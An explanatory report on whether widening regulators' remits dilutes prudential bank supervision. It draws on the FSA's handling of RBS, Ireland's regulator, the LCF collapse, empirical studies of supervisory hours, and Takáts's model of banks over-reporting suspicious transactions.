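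The other priority was Basel II. The earlier rules set a bank's capital requirement using simple categories, counting a corporate loan at its full value and a residential mortgage at half. Basel II let large banks use their own models, if supervisors approved them, to calculate how risky their assets were. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred models and asset categories. Checking them took "a very significant proportion" of the FSA's specialist prudential staff time in 2006 and 2007. This work did nothing to prepare RBS for the crisis, because the new rules still required far too little capital overall.

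Checking banks' models under Basel II took specialists away from simpler questions, such as how much RBS had borrowed and how soon it would have to repay. This complicates the usual account, in which conduct work pushed out prudential work, because the checks were themselves prudential and a supervisor with no conduct duties would have had to make them too.

### Why the leaders looked elsewhere

FSA leaders gave banks' soundness a low priority partly because they thought banks were sound. Like most regulators and central bankers at the time, they believed that financial innovation had made the system more stable. Directors told the review team they had considered a freeze in lending between banks so unlikely that they never explicitly addressed it. The FSA had also deliberately made supervising liquidity a low priority.

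When markets seized up in the summer of 2007, the FSA's duties stayed the same, but its board shifted its attention within weeks and in September discussed the strain on bank funding in detail. Conduct duties evidently did not stop the board from looking at banks once its members saw a danger. The board had also paid attention to the finances of some kinds of firm before then. After Equitable Life, a life insurer that could not meet its guarantees to customers, closed to new business in 2000, the FSA substantially changed how it regulated insurers. Its leaders seem to have focused on the most recent scandal.

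Combining the two duties could still have made the mistake worse. If the FSA had supervised only the soundness of firms, its board would have had many more meetings in which to discuss soundness, even in years when everyone expected calm. In the foreword to the RBS report, the FSA's chairman argued that an agency with both duties is liable to turn away from prudential issues when they seem quiet. Dilution could plausibly happen this way, with leaders who wrongly expect calm giving their attention to other duties. But more discussion of banks would have helped only if someone had challenged that expectation.

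Politicians also pressed for lighter regulation. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That month the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that the FSA was impeding business. The FSA's chairman at the time replied by letter that it had only six people supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA's board saw the letter and did not object. Ministers and FSA leaders treated thin staffing as an achievement, so the shortage of supervisors was partly a result of the light-touch approach.

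In 2005 supervisors identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that growth targets were for the bank's board to set, and asked for better stress tests instead. By 2007 they trusted RBS enough to grant it a "regulatory dividend", which meant less intensive supervision as a reward for good controls and cooperation. The number of issues they required it to address fell from 42 in 2005 to 16.

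Dilution does not explain these decisions. The supervisors had found time to study the property loans, and they shortened the list because they trusted the bank's managers. The FSA's response to RBS's bid for ABN AMRO was weak partly because its team was badly overstretched in 2007. But the FSA did assign staff to the bid, and it concentrated them on the wrong question. It also did not have to approve the takeover, and it regarded strategy as a matter for RBS.

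The FSA was reviewing its own conduct, so it had reason to stress widely shared errors and pressure from ministers. But the chairman who wrote the foreword had arrived only in September 2008, and the FSA acknowledged that senior managers had made serious mistakes. By 2011 the government had also decided to break up the FSA, so the review's criticism of combined duties supported a reform already under way.

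### Ireland

Ireland's Financial Regulator also combined prudential supervision with consumer protection. It opened in 2003 as a partly separate body within the central bank. Over the next five years, Irish banks borrowed heavily abroad and lent to property buyers and developers. In September 2008, as property prices fell and foreign lenders withdrew, the state guaranteed the banks' liabilities.

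Honohan, Donovan and colleagues (2010) investigated the regulator and the central bank for *The Irish Banking Crisis*. Patrick Honohan was the central bank's governor by then, but not during the boom. The team read internal files and board papers and conducted about 120 hours of interviews.

Many people thought that the regulator had given consumer issues too high a priority, but the investigators said in a footnote that they had found "no solid indications" that this had impeded its prudential work. The board's membership helps explain the perception. The investigators' list of members includes the regulator's consumer director throughout the period, but not the assistant director general in charge of prudential supervision. However, the holder of the prudential post joined the board on becoming chief executive in 2006, so the board then had a member who knew the subject.

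Honohan and colleagues report that the regulator had no more than two prudential staff for each major firm, and struggled to recruit because banks and other private firms paid so well. Work on Basel II occupied a significant share of this small staff. Moving even a few people from consumer work could therefore have made a real difference, but only if they had examined the loans themselves. Supervisors mostly checked governance and risk models and did not look closely at the security behind large loans to developers, so they failed to realise how badly a fall in property prices would hurt the banks.

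The investigators thought that better information would not have been enough unless the regulator was also more willing to challenge banks. The regulator's staff knew that a bank could appeal to senior officials and have an intrusive demand set aside. Two attempts to turn broad principles into firmer requirements, a compliance statement by directors and a code of corporate governance, failed after industry lobbying. In one important case, the regulator found serious weaknesses at a bank and wrote to it about them for years without getting them fixed. Before 2008, the regulator did not penalise any bank for breaking prudential rules.

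This deference had several sources. Officials promoted Ireland's "user-friendly" regulation to attract international financial business. They feared that tougher rules would cost Irish banks market share or bring down the property market. According to Honohan and colleagues, staff never believed that any of the banks had serious underlying problems. In its 2007 report on financial stability, the central bank predicted a "soft landing" for property prices without any calculation to support it. The International Monetary Fund had praised the Irish system the year before, which would have reassured anyone with doubts.

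A later inquiry by the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, agreed on the main points. Its report, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), blames the regulator's "light touch" and non-intrusive approach, and finds that the central bank underestimated the risks. It says the soft-landing theory was almost universally accepted until 2008 and largely untested.

The Irish evidence weakens the case that conduct duties were the main problem at the FSA. Ireland's regulator had similar duties, and it also had few staff, trusted banks' own controls and believed in the boom. Investigators with full access found no clear sign that consumer work interfered with other supervision, though they may have missed a subtle effect, since they do not appear to have compared the hours spent on each task. The evidence that deference to the industry was a problem is much stronger, because the investigators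 could point to particular demands that senior officials dropped and rules that the industry defeated.

### Did separate prudential supervisors do better?

The FSA expected a regulator devoted to prudential issues to keep its focus even when the world thought banks were safe. Countries that already had such a regulator had a mixed record in the financial crisis, though they should have done better if the FSA was right.

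Australia set up a separate prudential supervisor in 1998, and none of its main banks failed in the crisis. But Australia also benefited from strong demand for its mineral exports, and the government guaranteed banks' deposits and borrowing in 2008. The same supervisor had failed to prevent the collapse of HIH, a large insurer, in 2001.

Before the crisis, the Netherlands had split prudential and conduct supervision between its central bank and a conduct authority. In 2008 the Dutch state still had to put €10 billion into ING and buy the Dutch businesses of Fortis, which had joined RBS in taking over ABN AMRO. The Dutch authorities could have blocked that takeover, but the finance minister approved it in September 2007 on the central bank's advice. The central bank misjudged one of the worst bank deals of the period even though it was not also responsible for conduct.

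Singapore, by contrast, kept both duties in a single authority, and its main banks came through safely. Separating the duties was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The countries are too few, and their economies and banks too different, to show how much it mattered.

### London Capital & Finance

Britain's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), supervised about 26,000 firms when it started in 2013. In April 2014 it took over regulating consumer credit from another agency, which added roughly 50,000 firms, from payday lenders to car dealers that arranged loans. Many of these firms later left the market or failed to obtain full authorisation.

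The FCA could not watch all these firms closely. It assigned named supervisors to the largest and put most others in a "flexible" group, which it supervised mainly through projects covering many firms and by responding to complaints and other warnings. London Capital & Finance (LCF), a firm in this group, sold savers "mini-bonds", which are loans to a company and are hard to sell on. A company did not generally need the FCA's permission to issue them, but LCF had permission for other activities and advertised its authorised status. When LCF collapsed in January 2019, more than 11,000 people had about £237 million invested in it.

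Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired appeal judge, investigated the FCA's handling of the firm and reported in 2020. She did not accept the FCA's growth as an excuse. FX News Group's *FCA under fire for failures of LCF regulation* reports that the investigation found the FCA had not done its job in a way that met its statutory objectives, and that the bondholders were entitled to more protection "in all the circumstances". The FCA accepted all nine recommendations she made to it.

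The large number of firms the FCA supervised helps explain why nobody looked closely at LCF without being prompted, but it is a less convincing explanation for how the FCA responded to warnings. Neil Liversidge, a financial adviser, wrote to the FCA about LCF in 2015, and members of the public phoned with their own doubts. FCA staff repeatedly made the firm correct misleading advertisements but did not ask what the repeated breaches implied about its business. Gloster also found that staff lacked the training to recognise signs of fraud in a firm's accounts. A supervisor with tens of thousands of firms has to rely on such warnings, so it needs staff who can tell which ones are serious.

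Gloster's investigation was cautious about whether better supervision would have prevented the losses, finding it "at the least, possible" that the FCA would have stopped LCF from taking in so much money (quoted in Bond Review's *Takeaways from the Gloster report*). The losses were terrible for many savers but did not threaten the financial system, so the case is evidence of limited attention to small firms, not of neglect of a severe risk in the sense used here.

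It also complicates the argument for narrower remits. FCA staff set aside some warnings about LCF because issuing mini-bonds was not a regulated activity. Gloster criticised them for treating the legal limits of their remit as a reason not to look at the firm as a whole. LCF's authorised business was a small part of its activity, and examining it alone could not have revealed the danger to customers.

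## What happens when supervisors have less time per firm

An inquiry into one failed firm can establish what overstretched staff missed, but not how the firm would have fared if they had had more time. Economists have studied that question by comparing many banks. A direct comparison of supervisory hours with later trouble shows almost no benefit from supervision, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them. At the Federal Reserve, the worst-rated banks receive more than three times as many hours as the best-rated (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021, *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*). The more convincing studies therefore examine banks that gained or lost attention for reasons unrelated to their own condition.

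### The office that moved to Dallas

In September 1983, the national regulator of savings and loan associations, which are mortgage lenders, moved a supervisory office from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The office covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. The move was hasty and the relocation terms were poor, so 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 lenders between them. A few years later, three lenders per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

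Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a draft of an article published in 2021, used the move as a natural experiment. The lenders had not caused it, and the federally chartered ones still had to obey the same national rules as those in other districts. Kandrac and Schlusche compared how the two groups' share of assets in commercial property, land development and construction loans, and certain subsidiaries changed. Congress had only recently given these lenders much freedom to make such investments, which were riskier than home mortgages.

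Before the move, the share followed parallel trends in the two groups. Afterwards it rose by an average of about 3.5 percentage points more in the affected district, and the gap passed seven points by the end of 1985. The affected lenders also grew 15–21% larger than they otherwise would have. They reported slightly better capital ratios, but only by counting items such as goodwill. Relative to other lenders, their core capital fell by about 1% of assets, which was more than the average lender then had in tangible capital. The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of inspections.

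The falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended, is unlikely to explain the pattern. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had different supervisors, showed no such shift.

Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervisors, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They got these figures by combining the change in lending with a separate model of failures in other districts, a calculation they describe as naive. The figures are much less certain than the change in lending. Insolvent lenders also appear to have stayed open longer. Among lenders that failed, those in the affected district were about three times as likely to have been short of the required capital a year before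 failing.

The case is extreme, because supervision almost disappeared for two years. Examiners in this system checked the books for technical compliance, while supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers and demanded changes. The move eliminated nearly all the supervisors but reduced examinations per lender by only 28%, although many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day. These routine checks evidently did not make up for the loss of the supervisors' judgement. Because the loss of supervisors and the drop in examinations happened at the same time, the study cannot show how much harm each caused.

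### Ordinary differences in hours

Smaller differences in attention seem to matter too. Supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts give extra time to the largest banks in their district. A bank that ranks fourth in one district might rank tenth in another. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), reported that a district's five largest banks received 15–50% more hours than banks of similar size outside the top five in their own districts.

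Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, matched these top-ranked banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. The downturn result is the most relevant to severe risks, because hidden weaknesses become dangerous in downturns.

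A matched comparison is weaker evidence than the Dallas move, because the largest bank in a region might be more cautious for reasons of its own, such as its local prominence, and no list of controls can rule this out. Studies that rely on other sources of variation reach similar conclusions. Rezende and Wu used the size limits that determine how often a bank must be examined. They found that banks with more examinations had fewer loan losses and late payments, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's (2017) summary in an earlier draft of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. But Kandrac and Schlusche also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was.

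### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Eisenbach and colleagues go further by modelling how the Federal Reserve divides its hours among banks. In simplified form, the probability that a bank gets into trouble next year is

Φ(r − γ(log H − α log A)),

where r is the bank's own riskiness, H is the hours supervisors spend on it and A is its assets. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. The number γ measures how much supervision helps, and α measures how quickly the necessary hours rise with a bank's size. Supervisors have a fixed total of hours and divide them to make trouble as unlikely as possible, giving some banks more weight than others.

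The study estimates γ from three sources of variation in supervisors' hours. First, supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in a district. Second, small, sound banks need a full examination only every other year, so supervisors' hours are concentrated in years fixed in advance. Third, the hours spent on a bank vary with the amount of work that other banks in the same district require.

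Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of failing or receiving one of the two worst ratings in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks already in poor condition, the reduction is about eight percentage points. The extra hours mainly made very bad results less likely and had little effect on a bank's average performance.

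The estimates for failure alone are less reliable. They imply that doubling the hours would cut the annual chance of failure by about one percentage point, but the average chance was only 0.5%, so the true effect cannot be that large. The variation from other banks' needs showed no clear effect on failure, and the variation from size rank was uninformative because only one of the top-ranked banks failed. We therefore have good evidence that supervisors' time prevents serious trouble at individual banks, but much less evidence about the rarest and most damaging failures.

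Eisenbach and colleagues also use the model to estimate that banks would have been about 10% less likely to get into trouble during the financial crisis and its immediate aftermath if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis with its 2014 staff. After 2008, the Federal Reserve moved hours from small banks to large ones, roughly halving the small banks' share. They estimate that this reduced risk at the large banks but raised it by more at the small ones, so the average bank became riskier. That average counts every bank equally, but the failure of a very large bank can damage the whole economy, so the Federal Reserve may still have been right to make the change.

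Supervisors spend more time on risky banks than on safe ones, but the model suggests that the difference should be larger. They give extra weight to safer banks, which weakens their response to risk by about 30%. They may worry too much about the small chance that a sound bank will fail, or underestimate the chance that a weak one will. Narrowing their remit would not correct either mistake.

### When one bank's needs take time from another

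Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors spend less time on a bank when other banks in its district need more, even if the bank itself has not changed. This is direct evidence that competing demands displace attention. It also suggests that the fixed budget of hours in the earlier worked example is realistic, at least in the short run.

Researchers at the New York Fed reported in a column for VoxEU, an economics website, that when banks in a district are in distress, supervisors spend less time on small banks and the same amount on large ones. The political scientists Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach use the term "policy triage" for this kind of choice, in which an overloaded agency decides which duties to neglect. Triage by size preserves supervision of the banks whose failure would do the most harm, but it works less well when the danger lies in a bank that has recently grown,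 as Silicon Valley Bank had.

The financial crisis shows how a growing remit can make supervisors' time scarce. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under the Federal Reserve's supervision in 2008, while many existing banks were becoming riskier. Total supervisory hours eventually rose by about half, but a significant part of the increase went to the new firms. Eisenbach and colleagues measure scarcity by how much good one more hour would do. By that measure, hours became over 50% scarcer by 2009, and the shortage lasted until about 2014. The new firms and the worsening banks both contributed, but Eisenbach and colleagues do not estimate how much of the shortage each caused.

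### Closed offices and distant examiners

Supervisors can also learn less about a bank even when they spend as many hours on it. Between 2002 and 2013, the federal banking agencies closed some of their local offices and moved their work to offices further away. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) compares small banks that lost their nearby supervisors with banks in the same county supervised by a different office, so both groups had the same local economy. The agencies tended to close offices because the workload elsewhere in the region had fallen, not because of the condition of nearby banks.

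Banks that lost their local supervisory office increased their lending by 6–10%, especially riskier loans such as those for commercial property. A standard measure of their risk of insolvency rose by 19–32% of its average. They set aside less money for bad loans, did so later, and paid larger dividends. Banks that lost their office before the 2008–2009 crisis had more bad loans and were more likely to fail during it. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela also found, in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, that affected banks paid out cash, borrowed more and lent more.

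Banks became less safe when their supervisors moved away. If living near bankers had made supervisors lenient, a form of regulatory capture, the banks should have become safer. Closeness may still have compromised some supervisors, but its benefits appear to have outweighed the harm among small American banks.

More lending is not harmful in itself, and some of the extra loans probably went to sound borrowers. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a presentation from Columbia University's policy school, SIPA, describes research on failing banks in which stricter supervision led to earlier closures and lower costs for the insurance fund, but also made credit harder to get. The increase in failures makes it unlikely that the banks in the study by Lim and colleagues had merely been freed from overly cautious supervision.

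In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied what examiners learn by being present at a bank, using 25,245 confidential ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from the previous rating and the bank's financial figures, plus share-price data where available. These predictions explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers then measured how far each actual rating differed from the prediction, because the difference may reflect something an examiner learned inside the bank.

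The average departure from the prediction was 0.219 of a grade on the five-grade scale. Examiners who worked off-site stayed closer to the prediction by about 12% of that average, and those based more than 50 miles away by about 15%. Together, the two conditions reduced the departure by about a third. The effect of distance remained when the same bank got a different examiner, but the effect of off-site work weakened.

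Examiners who visit a nearby bank evidently rely less on public figures, but this does not show that they judge the bank more accurately. A rating that differs from the predicted one may reflect insight or error. Beyhaghi and colleagues argue that the differences reflect insight, partly because they predict what banks do next. After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a bank had 5.9% fewer assets and a higher capital ratio. But a bad rating puts pressure on a bank to shrink even if the examiner was wrong. After a rating better than predicted, a bank later had more bad loans, the opposite of what would be expected if the examiner had found hidden strengths. The lenient rating may have encouraged the bank to take more risk, or the examiner may have missed a problem.

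Most of these researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, which gave them access to confidential records but also benefits from evidence that supervision works. It is therefore reassuring that Lim and colleagues agree, since they work at universities and collected the office locations themselves. As Tarullo observes, the studies together suggest that supervision has made banks safer, but they do not show that it is effective enough to counter serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules.

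### How much the workload has grown

Federal Reserve supervisory staff grew by about half, from 2,448 in 2001 to about 3,700 in 2022. Tarullo compiled these figures from several sources and offers them only as a rough comparison. Over a similar period, the five largest bank holding companies more than tripled in size after inflation. Their trading assets, which are harder to examine than ordinary loans, grew from about $340 billion in 1999 to $2.1 trillion in 2024. Even before staff cuts began in 2025, supervisors had far more assets to watch per person than a generation earlier.

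But assets per supervisor overstate the loss of attention, because a bank twice as large does not take twice as long to supervise. Tarullo accepts this but considers the saving modest. Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate of α, about 0.6, implies a larger one. A bank with 10% more assets would need only 6% more hours for the same level of safety, and a bank three times as large would need about 1.9 times as many hours. The Federal Reserve's staff grew by a factor of about 1.5, and it had fewer small banks to visit because so many had merged.

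This estimate suggests there is a shortfall, but a much smaller one than the raw figures imply. It probably understates the problem at the largest banks, because the value of α comes from comparing banks of different sizes and does not fully account for the largest banks' move from lending into trading and derivatives. An agency could have enough examiners for such a bank but too few who understand its business.

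### From less time to a wider remit

All these studies vary how much attention a bank receives or how close its supervisors are. None follows a group of supervisors whose list of subjects grew while their staff stayed the same. The dilution argument requires that a new duty takes time from severe risks, and that the lost time allows those risks to grow. The studies support the second claim, at least for serious trouble at individual banks, but they support the first only where the competing demand comes from another bank.

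In the Dallas case, supervisors left. Giving examiners a new subject to cover at the same bank might have a different effect, because they may learn something about the bank's other risks from it, as in the earlier example of mortgage files, and they may get extra staff.

If a new duty took a tenth of the hours spent on a bank, nobody replaced those hours, and the new work revealed nothing about the bank's finances, the figures from Eisenbach and colleagues would imply that the annual chance of severe stress rises by about a quarter of a percentage point, from 5.3% to about 5.5%. That is a small increase in risk to accept for one important duty, but the increases from several such duties would add up. The calculation treats all hours as equally useful. The harm would be smaller if managers cut the least valuable work, and could be much larger if they cut the few hours examiners have for dangers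 that are not on any list.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over consumer supervision only for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, which offers a possible test of whether consumer work had been crowding out work on solvency. If it had, banks just above that line should have become safer than those just below it, because their prudential supervisors had one fewer subject to cover. But the Federal Reserve also has to examine banks above the line more often, so a researcher would need to separate the effect of a narrower remit from the effect of more frequent examinations.

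## What wider supervision costs firms, and the over-reporting of suspicious transactions

Supervision can make banks safer, but the banks pay for much of it. The most visible costs are staff and computer systems. Banks employ compliance officers to gather documents, answer examiners and correct the problems they find, and buy software to monitor transactions and keep records. Managers and directors also spend time on supervisors' demands, though few accounts show this because the bank would pay their salaries anyway. Delay is also expensive, because a bank that waits a year for merger approval loses whatever the merger would have earned in that year.

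Lending rose after local supervisory offices closed, which suggests that supervision can also stop banks from doing some business. Some of the extra loans went bad, so only part of the lending that supervision prevents counts as a cost.

Other costs vary little with a bank's size. Anti-money-laundering law requires every bank to write internal procedures, appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and arrange independent tests. A bank with 20 employees can do this on a smaller scale than a bank with 20,000, but its costs are not proportionally lower.

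### Estimates of the cost

Most estimates of compliance costs come from asking firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) instead uses government data on how many people each workplace employs in each occupation and what it pays them. The researchers used a second database, which describes the tasks in each occupation, to estimate how much of its work consists of complying with rules. If a bank pays $1 million to compliance officers, who do nothing else, and $10 million to loan officers, who spend 4% of their effort on compliance, the method would attribute $1.4 million of the bank's wages to regulation.

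US firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on compliance in 2002–2014 under a strict definition of compliance work, or 3.33% under a looser one that includes corporate tax. The total for 2014 was as much as $239 billion, or $289 billion on a wider count. Figures in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* imply that both measures rose by only 7–8% over the period. That is much slower than the growth in the length of financial laws, although the estimate covers every industry and every kind of regulation.

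In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang also report that firms with around 500 employees spend a share of wages on compliance about 47% greater than the smallest firms do, and that the share falls again among larger firms. The smallest firms likely spend a smaller share in part because many laws exempt very small employers.

In banking, compliance seems to weigh more heavily on small firms. In a survey of community banks reported by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2016, compliance took 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, but only 2.9% at banks with $1–10 billion. A shop with ten employees is exempt from many federal rules, but a bank of that size still needs the full anti-money-laundering programme. However, the banks estimated their own costs, at a time when small banks were asking Congress for relief.

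The wage-based method leaves out lawyers and consultants whom firms hire from outside, though this matters little for finance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that published a summary of the research, cites surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of the financial sector's compliance costs. A more serious gap is that the method relies on typical tasks for each occupation. If examiners asked a bank's loan officers for twice as much paperwork, the estimate would not rise unless the bank changed whom it employed. The method would therefore miss much of the burden of closer scrutiny of a bank's procedures.

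None of these estimates subtracts the benefits of compliance. If a compliance officer stops a bank from making loans that would have ruined it, the estimates include the officer's salary but not the benefit of avoiding the bank's failure. A critic who wants to call the spending excessive also needs an estimate of what it prevents.

### The cost of many duties and the cost of strict ones

Critics of scope creep also need to know how much of the cost comes from the number of subjects that supervisors cover. The Basel II work on banks' models was very expensive even though it concerned only solvency, while a wide remit can be cheap if most of its duties require only a short form. The wage estimates cannot separate the effect of a wide remit from that of demanding duties, because they add together everything a firm does to comply with government rules.

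Anti-money-laundering duties offer a better measure, because banks usually have separate staff for them. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published figures for 11 banks. The direct costs of these duties in 2018 were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Together with the St. Louis survey, this suggests that the duties make up perhaps a quarter of compliance costs at very small banks. This estimate is rough, because the two studies used different banks and definitions, but it implies that most compliance costs at these banks would remain even if Congress repealed the duties.

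Removing a subject from a supervisor's remit would save firms less than repealing the underlying legal duty. If bank examiners stopped checking for money laundering, the law would still require banks to monitor customers and report suspicious transactions. Banks would save only the cost of preparing for examinations and of correcting faults that only an examiner would object to.

### Reports about customers

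Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks send two main kinds of report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Criminals avoid these reports by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, so since 1996 banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks as if it may involve a crime. The law leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot learn exactly how to avoid a report.

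FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest totals as 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. The number of suspicious activity reports has grown by about 12% since fiscal year 2022. Casinos, brokers and money transmitters file them as well as banks. In fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN, ten large institutions filed about 45% of suspicious activity reports.

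Writing suspicious activity reports is a small part of the work. A 2018 survey of 19 financial institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, the large banks' lobby group, found that in 2017 they employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on money-laundering and sanctions compliance. Staff reviewed about 16 million alerts produced by the institutions' systems and filed some 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts.

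Failing to report suspicious transactions can be extremely expensive for a bank, while filing thousands of useless reports carries no similar penalty. Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) reports that the Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against the bank in October 2026. The bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the Bank Secrecy Act. It had failed to report over $5 billion of suspicious transactions on time, and its software had not properly monitored trillions of dollars of payments. It must now pay a third party to search old transactions for any it should have reported.

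### Why a bank reports too much

Takáts (2006) built the first formal model of the effects of this imbalance in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. The title comes from the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may or may not be money laundering. The bank can spend money to monitor it and learn whether it looks suspicious, but never knows for certain whether it is laundering. The bank then decides whether to file a report, at further cost. The government sees only whether the bank has reported, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank's staff know about a customer. The government decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report.

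The bank compares the cost of a report with the fine it can expect if it stays silent. It will report even an innocent-looking transfer when

c < b × I × F,

where c is the cost of a report, b is the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is really laundering, I is the chance that the government discovers laundering in an unreported transfer, and F is the fine.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and that monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both laundering and legal transfers. The bank will then find 108 transfers suspicious, of which 9 are laundering and 99 are legal. The other 892 will look innocent, but one of them is laundering. Suppose also that a report costs $100 and that the government discovers the truth about 1% of unreported transfers. If the fine for failing to report laundering is F, the expected fine for not reporting an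 innocent-looking transfer is F × 1/892 × 1/100. This exceeds the $100 cost of a report once F is above about $8.9 million, and the bank will then report all 1,000 transfers.

In Takáts's model, the government investigates each transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. When the bank reports only suspicious transfers, the government discovers the truth about 74% of reported transfers, or close to it, if it does so for 1% of unreported ones. When the bank reports everything or nothing, the government cannot tell transfers apart and discovers the truth about 9% of them.

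| Fine for a missed case | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Laundering among reported transfers | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 9% |
| $176,000 to $8.9 million | 108 | 1 in 12 | 67% |
| Over $8.9 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

In this example, a fine has to be at least about $176,000 to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Raising it too far destroys the information that monitoring produces. That is worse than having no fines, because the government catches no more criminals than it would without fines, and the bank has paid for monitoring and 1,000 reports.

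In one respect, the problem is less severe in practice than in the model. Suspicious activity reports include a written account of what the bank saw, so a careful investigator can distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one. But the investigator has to read the account first, which is harder when there are millions of reports.

### What Takáts recommends

Takáts's first remedy is to lower fines for missed reports, because banks in this system are honest informants and a penalty designed to deter criminals distorts what they report. Supervisors could also promise banks with a good reporting record a period without fines.

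The second remedy is a fee for each report. It addresses a problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, in which one reward cannot guide two tasks. A fine large enough to make a bank monitor its customers may also make it report all of them, especially if reports cost little to file. A fee would discourage weak reports without weakening the reason to monitor. The government could return the money to the industry, so that banks would pay no more on average but would still have a reason to be selective about what they report.

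The model also implies that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, so a bank that does not report is more likely to be fined, and a smaller fine has the same effect. Congress instead toughened the penalties after the terrorist attacks of September 2001.

Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software in the example cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would report everything once the fine reached about $890,000. Takáts expects a similar problem wherever the law punishes only omissions, as with auditors' disclosures and product safety warnings. A duty on AI developers to report incidents could have the same flaw.

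### How well the evidence fits

Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines rose steeply, and the number of reports from banks grew faster each year after 2001 than before. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed roughly constant. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports defensively, whether or not they found the conduct suspicious.

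These data fit the theory but do not test it closely. FinCEN's own fines for failures to report began only in 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, though other penalties had risen earlier. Federal agents also had other work after September 2001. Nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder, so the fall in prosecutions might partly reflect a fall in crime. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the remedies as suggestions for debate.

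More pressure and more reports do not always mean worse information. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections with banks not inspected at the time. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The model could still be right, since it predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes too strong, and Italian banks may have been below that point.

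### How many reports investigators use

In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, institutions that kept records said that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figure counts only the occasions when investigators contacted the bank, and they can learn from a report without doing so. It also comes from a group that wants lighter duties for banks, which often cite it as evidence that most reports are useless.

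Official figures are much more favourable. According to FinCEN, 464 agencies can search the reports directly, and government users ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, 88.6% of cases opened that year had a main subject who appeared in at least one report. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations into organised crime and drugs, 38.8% of those into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism.

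The banks measure the share of reports that help an investigation, while the agencies measure the share of investigations that reports help. Both figures can be right, because a few thousand useful reports could serve most investigations even if millions of others served none. Across the five programmes for which the FBI gives figures, subjects of FBI investigations appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, equal to roughly 0.4% of a year's filings. The share used by all investigators must be higher, since the FBI is only one of hundreds of agencies with access to the reports.

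FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users, and 90% said the data helped them identify new leads. It acknowledges that a low response rate may make the results less useful. People who find the reports valuable are probably more likely to answer, and none of them pays for the reports.

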